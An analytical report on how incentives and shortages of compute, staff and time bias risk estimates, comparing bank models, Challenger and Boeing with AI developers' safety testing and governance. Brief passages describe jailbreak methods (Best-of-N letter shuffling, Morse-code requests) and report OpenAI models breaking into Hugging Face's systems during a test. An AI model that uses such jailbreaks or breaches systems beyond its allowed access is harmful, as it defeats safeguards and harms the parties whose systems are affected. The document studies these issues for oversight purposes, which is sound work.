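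A fresh test works because the luck that helped a model win doesn't carry over. However, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that when researchers use statistical models to evaluate decisions, training the evaluation model on separate data isn't enough to rule out false gains. A second safety test also needs more than new data, because it can repeat the first test's error if both rest on the same mistaken assumption about how attackers behave.

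A company that tried to deter dishonest reports by disciplining assessors whenever a model proved riskier than reported would punish people who had told the truth. In the threshold example with a limit of 1 in 1,000, 88 percent of the approved models are riskier than their reports state, though the assessors reported honestly. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg argued that if misleading forecasts were honest mistakes, their errors would be spread more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that this needn't hold among projects chosen on the basis of their forecasts. They accept that deception happens, but not that cost overruns prove it. Eliasson (2024) adds in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* that psychological and political biases certainly exist, but that how much they contribute is an open question.

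## What studies of business forecasts, bank risk models and engineering failures found

Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's risk estimates against what happened, because the estimates are mostly private and serious accidents are rare. Researchers have compared estimates with outcomes for company budgets, transport projects and bank loans. Official inquiries have examined who knew what before two engineering disasters.

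### Company budgets

Companies seldom let researchers see their budgets, but one multinational with more than 100,000 employees did. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) compared the planned and actual spending of the company's 20 business units from 2002 to 2006. In 83 percent of cases, the units invested less than they had budgeted. They also sold less than they expected. The managers weren't optimistic about everything, since their forecasts of sales growth and operating cash flow were not significantly off.

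During those years headquarters sold stakes in other companies and received eight large sums that no unit had planned for, averaging about two and a half times the company's annual investment. Investment rose in the quarters when the money arrived, and powerful managers raised theirs about 40 percent more than their peers did. Glaser and colleagues measured power in six ways, including how long a manager had held senior posts and how closely the manager's background matched the chief executive's. *Opening the black box* (2013), the version published in *The Journal of Finance*, adds that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse.

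A manager's power was not significantly correlated with how much they over-budgeted. Managers across the company habitually padded their budgets. Connections mattered later, when headquarters was approving individual investments quickly and with less paperwork. An AI developer may face a similar situation when a new data centre opens and executives have to decide within days who gets the chips. A poorly connected safety team could then lose out on chips even if every team had inflated its annual request equally.

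This evidence comes from one company, though, and spending less than planned doesn't prove that a manager lied, since a project such as a factory extension can slip into the next year. Glaser and colleagues had no record of what the managers privately expected, so they couldn't separate deliberate padding from ordinary caution about running short. Their study also concerns asking for too much money, which is different from understating a danger.

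Grabner and Moers studied marketing budgets at a consumer-goods manufacturer in *Determinants and Consequences of Budget Reallocations*. They estimated the share each product line should have received, given its growth prospects and how strongly its sales responded to marketing. Lines that got more than that share tended to miss their sales targets, and managers were more likely to cut their budgets later in the year. This would make sense if weak lines had lobbied for money and head office later realized it. But lines that had received too little were no more likely to get extra money later. Grabner and Moers couldn't observe lobbying, and they accept that other causes, such as a habit of dividing money evenly, may explain part of the pattern. If AI developers reallocate compute the same way, a safety team that gets too little at the start of the year may not get more later.

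Top managers know about all this. In 2010 Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed finance chiefs at 992 Western European companies with several lines of business, and 115 replied. Just over half said that their divisions' cash-flow forecasts run too high, and only about a third considered the forecasts relatively reliable. The survey also asked which practices mattered for getting truthful forecasts:

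| Practice | Finance chiefs who rated it very or highly important |
|---|---|
| Tie division managers' pay to the whole company's performance | 73% |
| Require information that headquarters can verify | 69% |
| Demand a higher return than the company's capital really costs | 53% |
| Audit projects after the investment | 44% |
| Guarantee each division a minimum budget | 33% |
| Rotate managers between divisions | 13% |

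Paying managers based on company performance, the most popular practice, would be risky to copy for AI safety. A launch raises revenue this year, while an accident may come much later or mostly hurt people outside the company, so a manager paid this way could still want a low risk estimate. Relying on verifiable information should carry over better. Guaranteed budgets, the remedy in Ozbas's model, have fewer supporters than the theory would suggest. Later audits are also less common than expected, and Hoang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it is hard to tell a biased forecast from bad luck. Telling them apart would be nearly impossible for a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

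The survey records what finance chiefs believe about their subordinates, and nobody checked those beliefs against the companies' accounts. More than half the replies came from German-speaking countries. The survey is still useful evidence that executives expect slanted forecasts and have not found a way to stop them.

### Large transport projects

In their 2002 paper *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 20 percent for roads and 45 percent for railways. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They thought honest forecasters would have learned from their errors in that time, and concluded that lying was the best explanation for the underestimates.

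Their 2005 study of traffic forecasts found that new railways attracted only about half the expected passengers on average, while new roads carried slightly more traffic than expected. A general human tendency to optimism should have affected both. Railway promoters may have had to compete harder for public money, which would support the idea that competition distorts forecasts. Or rail traffic may be harder to predict, in which case choosing the most promising proposals would produce a larger selection effect.

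Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation showed that selection could also account for a good part of the cost overruns. Other critics, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object to the baseline used to measure overruns. If planners estimate the cost of a simple tramline and the city then adds stations, the higher bill is weak evidence that the original estimate was wrong. Similarly, if an AI model gets new tools after its risk report, an accident involving those tools wouldn't show that the assessor had slanted the report.

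Evidence for deception comes from interviews as well as cost overruns. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters who said their superiors had told them to revise their figures until a project looked worthwhile. Such interviews can reveal what people knew, which cost data can't, but they don't show how common the practice is. By 2009 Flyvbjerg, writing with Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo, described delusion and deception as complementary explanations. That seems right, but it leaves the share of each unknown. The question remains unsettled even in transport planning, where planners learn what a railway cost within a few years of forecasting it.

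### Banks' estimates of trading losses

Banks provide the strongest evidence, because their own risk estimates help determine their costs and the outcomes are known quickly. A bank has to fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses but is expensive. The international Basel standards let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so a lower risk estimate saves them money.

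For trading, the estimate is called value-at-risk, the daily loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If losses exceed that figure too often over a year, regulators require the bank to hold more capital. A bank that understates its risk therefore saves money now but may have to hold more capital later if markets move against it.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate bank should exceed its figure 0.63 times per quarter. The actual averages were as follows:

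| Period | Times losses exceeded the bank's figure, per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The banks were very cautious in the calm years before the financial crisis, with about a seventh of the expected number of excess losses. During the crisis they had more than twice the expected number. Over the whole period, they look accurate, even slightly cautious.

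Markets became much more volatile in the crisis, so this alone doesn't show that anyone slanted a report. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its stated figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. The effect was stronger at banks that traded more, after a fall in a bank's share price (when raising new capital is harder), and when the whole financial system was under stress.

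Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether the banks that lost capital in the crisis simply had bad models. A bank with up to four excess losses in the past year is in a green zone, while one with five enters a yellow zone, with closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from another excess loss because it already faces much of that scrutiny and those higher requirements. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just below it. The comparison assumes that the quality of a bank's model doesn't change sharply between four and five excess losses. That is plausible but not certain, since a model that has just failed five times may still be wrong.

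They also found a likely way that banks understate risk. A bank's risk estimate should rise after markets have been volatile, but it rose less when the bank was short of capital. Modellers can choose how much past volatility to take into account, so a bank with little capital may choose the amount that gives a lower estimate, without falsifying any numbers. An AI assessor has similar choices, such as how many attempts to allow a model on a dangerous task or which attacks to count as realistic.

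Tougher rules don't always improve risk reporting. Sizova finds that after a rule change meant to better capture US banks' trading risk, reported risk fell and underreporting increased. Yet in the same data, banks were slightly more likely to switch to models that required more capital than to models that required less. The models that required more capital then performed worse, so a model that looks cautious isn't necessarily accurate.

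Banks' risk estimates are checked against daily losses, a check that AI developers don't face. JPMorgan had to hold more capital after its trading losses exceeded its risk estimates too often. Sources familiar with the bank told Global Trading, in *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*, that the increase was automatic. Bankers blamed volatile markets, and they may have been right, but the rule depends only on how many such losses occur over 250 days. An AI developer might go that long without an event that tests its estimate of catastrophic risk. If banks underreport risk despite a daily check, the weaker checks at AI developers offer little reassurance.

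### Banks' estimates of loan defaults

Germany's introduction of model-based rules in 2007 created something close to an experiment. Banks that adopted the new system moved their loans into it one portfolio at a time, as regulators approved each model. The banks estimated the chance of default for all their corporate borrowers, but the estimates affected required capital only in approved portfolios. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the records of 45 such banks from 2008 to 2012 to test whether the estimates changed when they affected required capital.

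For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates helped set how much capital the bank had to hold. These estimates were too low in every year. The banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, so the same banks could evidently make reasonable forecasts when they had nothing to gain from a low one.

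Interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported. They charged 8.8 percent on average for loans in the approved portfolios and 7.9 percent for the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. A bank would not normally charge more for a loan it thought was safer. The interest rates are inferred from repayment records for a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the default data, but it is the closest these studies come to a private estimate of risk that can be compared with the reported one.

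The banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, since Behn and colleagues found no significant change when an existing borrower moved to the new system. But the gap was larger for loans made just after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues say explicitly that the paper isn't about outright fraud. They suggest that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable impressions into the models, such as doubts about a company's management. Similar omissions would be easy at an AI developer, where much of what testers learn about a model never becomes a score.

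Some of the pattern may come from selection. Banks had a reason to submit their most optimistic models first, and Behn and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done so, although regulators' checks made it difficult. Sorting the loans by reported risk creates another selection effect. Among the quarter of approved loans that looked safest, the banks expected 0.06 percent to default and 0.53 percent did. Among the riskiest-looking quarter, defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. Honest but noisy estimates would also be furthest below the actual default rates in the safest-looking group, but they would be too high in the riskiest-looking group, where the banks' estimates were still too low. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company, which random error in honest estimates wouldn't explain.

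Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates with the median for the same loan at the same time. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and the highest bank's averaged 69 percent above it. A bank's estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of a typical estimate, for each percentage point less capital it held. The link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect a more relaxed attitude to risk at banks with little capital.

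The effect was smaller for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, where more information is public and a bank has less room for judgement. That fits the economic theory of disclosure. The low-capital banks' risk estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, so these banks were apparently setting rates using information they left out of their risk reports.

Behn and colleagues find that banks understate risk most for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos find that they understate it most for risky ones. Both explain their result with the same curve linking default risk to required capital. The findings may differ partly because understatement can be measured either in percentage points or as a share of the estimate. Cutting a 5 percent default estimate by a tenth lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, but the same cut to a 0.5 percent estimate lowers it by only 0.05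 points. The curve explanation still deserves some suspicion because it is used to account for opposite findings.

Other work found less bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined 659 loans shared among nine large US banks in 2011. The banks often disagreed about the chance of default, but only a few were consistently high or low. They differed more systematically about how much they would lose after a default. These differences were large enough that one bank would need twice as much capital as another for identical loans. Banks that expected larger losses also took smaller shares of the loans, which suggests that they believed their own estimates. None of the nine was yet using its estimates to set its capital, which may be why the study found less bias. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, similarly attribute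 disagreement among lenders to differences in models and private information as well as to incentives.

Together, the bank studies strongly suggest that expert estimates change when money depends on them. The effect was moderate (about a quarter in Germany) where the studies could compare like with like. AI assessors probably have more room for judgement than loan officers, because there is no agreed formula for the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, and no second company estimates that chance for the same model before launch.

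But most of this evidence concerns pressure on a whole bank, which is closer to race pressure than to rivalry between teams. Plosser and Santos point out that a bank also divides its capital among its departments, which gives them the same incentive to report low risk. They didn't test this, though it matters most for AI developers. The German design could help a developer test it. The developer could ask its assessors for the same risk estimate on some models whose launch depends on the answer and on others whose launch doesn't, then check whether the estimates for the first group are lower relative to a blind retest.

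### The space shuttle Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the lower ones. For the shuttle's main engines alone, he recorded four views:

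| Who made the estimate | Chance of an engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

People further removed from those who had to sell the shuttle or its engines gave higher estimates of the risk, although four opinions are too few to prove anything. Two of the shuttle program's 135 flights ended with the loss of the vehicle and crew, or about 1 in 70. That rate is close to the engineers' estimates and far from 1 in 100,000.

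Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers gave their figure to reassure the government and keep their funding, or whether they believed it, which would mean they had talked remarkably little to their own engineers. In his memoir he describes asking a manager and three engineers at Marshall to write down privately the chance of an engine failure. The engineers' answers were all close to 1 in 200 or 300, while the manager, once pressed for a number, again gave 1 in 100,000. Giving the same figure in private suggests that the manager believed it, though a manager facing an investigator might not feel free to change the official figure.

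The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and the commission that investigated the accident concluded that the company had done so to accommodate a major customer. NASA's most senior officials never heard about the engineers' warning, so the report that reached them was optimistic by omission. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that those involved hadn't knowingly gambled with lives. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights that landed safely, and each time engineers and managers had come to accept a little more damage as normal.

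Feynman praised the checking of the shuttle's flight software, where he saw no gradual lowering of standards. A separate group tested the software, acting as the programmers' adversary. The software teams worked for the same agency as the rest of the programme, under the same budget and launch schedule, so outside pressure can't fully explain the bad estimates elsewhere. Investigators of the shuttle Columbia's loss in 2003 called for technical authority independent of the programme.

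Like NASA, AI developers have to estimate the risk of rare disasters for a system that keeps changing. Feynman could point to nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed, and ask why the shuttle's boosters should be thousands of times safer. A sceptical executive at an AI developer has no comparable record to check an estimate against.

### Boeing's delegated safety staff

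The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification of their own aircraft. Boeing pays employees called authorised representatives to check designs on the agency's behalf. An assessor inside an AI developer is in a similar position. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the aircraft's certification.

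The committee's 2020 report includes an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey covered more than the 737 MAX, and those who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it. Still, it shows that the problem was widespread and that Boeing's managers had the figures two years before the first crash.

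The report also describes what some representatives left out. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and the rules didn't require them to. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to avoid describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

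The internal Boeing documents in the House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX are better evidence of optimistic reporting than most accounts of corporate pressure, since they show what people knew and didn't pass on. They are weaker evidence about internal competition. Boeing was under pressure from rivals and customers. It was rushing to match a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and they chose the case because it ended in disaster. Earlier in 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department had reached a milder view, finding that the FAA had followed its certification process and that delegating work to manufacturers was sound.

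An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found that outside assessors can have the same conflict of interest if the company they assess chooses and pays them. For AI developers, the more immediate lesson from Boeing's ten-second test may be that a risk report can follow every rule and still mislead if the rules let its writers decide which bad results to mention.

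## How shortages of compute and staff can make a model look safer

Assessors who are short of compute or staff may find only a few bad results, so executives can be too reassured even if the assessors report them all. This is a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail a task it is capable of because the testers tried too few times, gave it poor tools, or had no expert free to work out what went wrong. A failed test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

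### Too few attempts

Some abilities show up only occasionally. If a model succeeds in a share p of independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model shows an ability in 0.5 percent of attempts, a team that can run only 100 attempts has a 39 percent chance of seeing it at least once, so the team will usually miss it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 99.3 percent. The last column of the table gives the success rate at which a model would still fail every attempt 5 percent of the time. That 5 percent is a common cut-off for deciding what a test can rule out.

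| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 0.5% ability at least once | Success rate still plausible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 3% |
| 600 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Even a success rate this low matters because outsiders may try far more often than the testers did. If users made a million attempts after release, about 5,000 would succeed.

The number of attempts also determines how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose executives think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has this ability. They should lower that to about 21 percent after 100 failures, and to 0.3 percent after 1,000. "We saw no sign of the ability" would be true in both cases, so a small budget can produce an optimistic report without anyone slanting it, unless the report states how much effort went into the test.

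Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that a model may refuse most queries yet give usable help on the few it answers. A model that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests still answers ten in every thousand.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there are twenty ways to phrase a request, and one works a tenth of the time while the others never work. The average success rate is again 0.5 percent. A tester who picks one phrasing at random and uses it 1,000 times has a 5 percent chance of seeing a success, while one who tries each phrasing five times, for only 100 attempts in total, has a 41 percent chance. A report that gives the number of attempts but not how much they varied can therefore still mislead.

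Attackers can try many variations of a request with little effort. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues changed harmful requests at random, for example by shuffling letters, until a model answered. Using up to 10,000 versions of each request, they got GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to answer 89 percent of them. Testers may also not think of the approach that works. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. The agenda concludes that current tests can't rule out any given harmful capability.

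### Weak tools and scarce experts

Better tools can change a result more than extra attempts, especially on long tasks. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a single mistake causes the attempt to fail. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in 12 percent of attempts. If better software around the model raises that to 97 percent per step, it completes the task in 54 percent. A company with a warning level of 50 percent would therefore find the model below that level with the weaker software and above it with the better software.

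A shortage of compute can also make a model look safer. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran several models through simulated attacks on computer networks. Raising the limit for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens to save compute would have reported the model as less capable than it would be for an attacker who could pay for more.

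Other work also suggests that limited testing understates a model's abilities, but gives less idea of by how much. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) cites studies in which different methods of prompting, steering or fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) exposed different fractions of a model's abilities. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, observed that models which fail without tools often succeed when testers elicit their abilities better. The size of the difference probably depends heavily on the task, so a company can't safely apply a correction measured on hacking tests to biology.

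Expert time is harder to increase than compute. A useful tester has to know the subject, know how AI models fail, and be able to design a valid test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that few people in any profession have all three skills, and that the shortage comes from how expertise develops, so higher pay won't quickly end it. A distinguished virologist who has never worked with a language model may write questions that are too easy, or give up on a model after prompting it badly.

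Short-staffed teams also miss faults in the test itself. If a tool times out or a file is missing, the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. Someone has to read the record of the attempt to notice this, and an automated test can produce more records than a small team can read. Most such faults lower the score, so leaving them uncorrected makes the model look safer.

The effort needed for testing may also rise with each new model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) assumes, in a theoretical model, that a fixed testing method covers no more, and perhaps less, of an AI model's behaviour as the AI becomes more capable, because longer, more intricate work takes more information to judge. This assumption is plausible, though it is not a measurement. If it holds, a safety team could be falling behind even if its budget stays the same.

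Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. The model may have seen the answers during training, or a lenient grader may accept a plan that would never work. *FUSE* also points out that testing knowledge alone overstates risk, since a model may know something dangerous and refuse to reveal it. A test result is therefore a lower bound only on the model's best performance at that test, and the real danger could be smaller than a high score suggests. But these errors come mainly from how people design and grade a test, while cutting the attempts, tools or time allowed will usually lower the score.

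### How developers describe their testing effort

*Frontier Lag*, which examines academic studies of AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration." The same is true of capability claims in developers' own reports.

Developers describe their methods in general terms. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 75 percent, a comparatively good score, for explaining why its testing should match what attackers could do. The framework lists techniques such as fine-tuning and having several copies of a model work together, and calls for testers to take account of attackers' resources. Stelling and colleagues wanted more detail on those resources and on how much compute the developer used for fine-tuning. An outsider still could not tell whether the developer had spent an afternoon or a month on fine-tuning.

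To interpret a failed test, an executive would need to know how many attempts the testers made, how much the attempts varied, what tools and compute each one had, and how many hours the experts spent. It would also help to know whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, because if they were, more effort might well have produced a worse result. The team can report this easily, since it only has to compare its last few rounds. Developers sometimes cut testing short because a launch date is close, but this information would also be useful when they are short of chips or people.

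### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Safety research, which looks for ways to make models less dangerous, also needs compute. The best-known dispute over compute for this research began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team worked on superintelligence alignment, the problem of how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Gan recounts that OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on this problem over the next four years.

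Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

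Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Later that summer Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered questions from US senators about the pledge. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

Both accounts could be true. Superalignment may have received little compute while other groups used a lot on work that OpenAI counted as safety. But the original announcement was about superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than safety in general. It was also unclear how the promised amount would change over time. If the pledge meant a fixed quantity of compute and the company's total doubled every year, the promised share would fall from 20 percent in 2023 to 10 percent a year later and 2.5 percent after three years. The four years end in mid-2027, and OpenAI appears not to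 have published figures that would let anyone check its progress.

Heads of research groups often want more compute than they get, and the theory of influence activity predicts that they will overstate their needs. But Leike had already resigned, so complaining couldn't get the team more compute. If Leike's account is right, even a public promise didn't protect a safety team from competing demands inside the company. His account is weaker evidence about risk reports, because Superalignment mainly did long-term research and he didn't say that anyone had slanted a test result.

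An unrelated 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI responded by introducing a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. Because it covers only some of OpenAI's work, this doesn't mean that a fifth of the company's compute goes to safety. But unlike a research team's allocation, the compute for monitoring grows automatically with the work being monitored.

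### What developers disclose now

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in publishing a figure. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, sets out how a developer could report its use of compute. The company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

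The 6 percent is a share of research compute, not of all Anthropic's compute. Gan takes the company's wider figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. The other 73 percent or more covered research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development took 73 percent of the total, safety's share of all compute would be about 4 percent. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods, and one is based on dollars while the other is based on computing.

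A single week may also be unrepresentative, since testing probably increases before a launch. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic plans its compute as a whole, not workload by workload. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's own caution that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. This is reasonable, since a team of fifty people studying how a model reaches its answers may use fewer chips than a single training run. The caution applies less to dangerous-capability tests, where more compute directly allows more and longer attempts.

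Gan cites outside estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Neither figure separates safety from the rest.

Safety research is difficult to separate from capability research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. A company could therefore describe the compute that builds such a system as an investment in safety, even though the same system would speed up the development of more dangerous models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a strict rule under which any work that improves capabilities at all counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases. Under their rule, some of Anthropic's 6 percent might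 count as capability research.

### How much difference more safety compute could make

Gan's model gives an idea of what is at stake when safety research gains or loses compute. It starts from the shares described earlier: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. It follows a lab for 18 months, from the point where AI fully automates software engineering until AI surpasses top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Safety research builds up knowledge at a speed proportional to

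½ + ½√(s / 5%)

where s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for instance because staff learn from models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Each month the lab faces some risk from running its current AI system and some from building a stronger one, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces both. If these monthly risks add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for a lab that keeps its starting shares. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement about one scenario.

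Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers don't lose more than a set amount of service. Safety's share of compute can rise to 14.8 percent, nearly three times its starting level. Learning speeds up by 36 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects for longer. If the starting probability is 25 percent, using the compute this way lowers it to 14 percent.

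The compute could also come from capability research. At the starting research share, each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Which source is better depends partly on how much of the compute that research frees at the end could serve customers. If all of it could, a delay deprives customers of a lot of compute, and in the model it is usually better to take compute from them now. But when capability research already has more than about 64 percent of the total, it is better to take compute from research, however much of the freed compute customers could use. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research, but acknowledges that the 73 percent figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below the cut-off.

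Gan tests rules that a regulator must fix before learning how well safety research works. How well these rules perform depends heavily on whether safety research also advances capability. If it doesn't, the chosen rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best that a fully informed regulator could do with the same kind of rule. If it does, the shortfall can reach 5.9 points, even though the regulator in the model sees exactly how much compute each activity uses, which no outsider can do at a real lab.

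All of these results depend on how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. The companion paper counts testing as part of safety research, but neither model includes an assessor who might fail to detect a danger. In Gan's calculations, taking compute away from safety therefore only makes catastrophe more likely. At a real company, the same cut could also lower the reported risk, because assessors would run fewer and weaker tests.

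## How launch deadlines affect testing and approval

Testers can run short of time as well as compute and staff. A fixed launch date limits how long they can test. It also makes bad news harder to act on, because executives who do so may have to disappoint customers or let a rival launch first. How executives respond depends partly on who can stop a launch and what else that person is responsible for.

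### Who can approve or stop a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put at least one step between the testers and the launch. The table compares the rules that the three companies published in 2025:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Early-warning tests and, for dangerous models, a safety case |
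| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts | Not spelled out |
| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Oversight | Board's safety committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, informed before launch | An internal council reviews how the framework is working |
| Does the decision-maker also answer for the product? | Yes | Yes, at least the chief executive | Unclear |

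Anthropic requires a second person to agree, but in 2024 it named Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan is also the company's chief science officer, and his research helps produce the models. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy with version 3.0, which introduced published Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the members of its governance bodies, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them run products.

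OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the company's advisory group as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", so some members may lead teams that want the launch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's November statement, says the group sometimes reviews the decisions made at each stage, so some decisions presumably never reach it.

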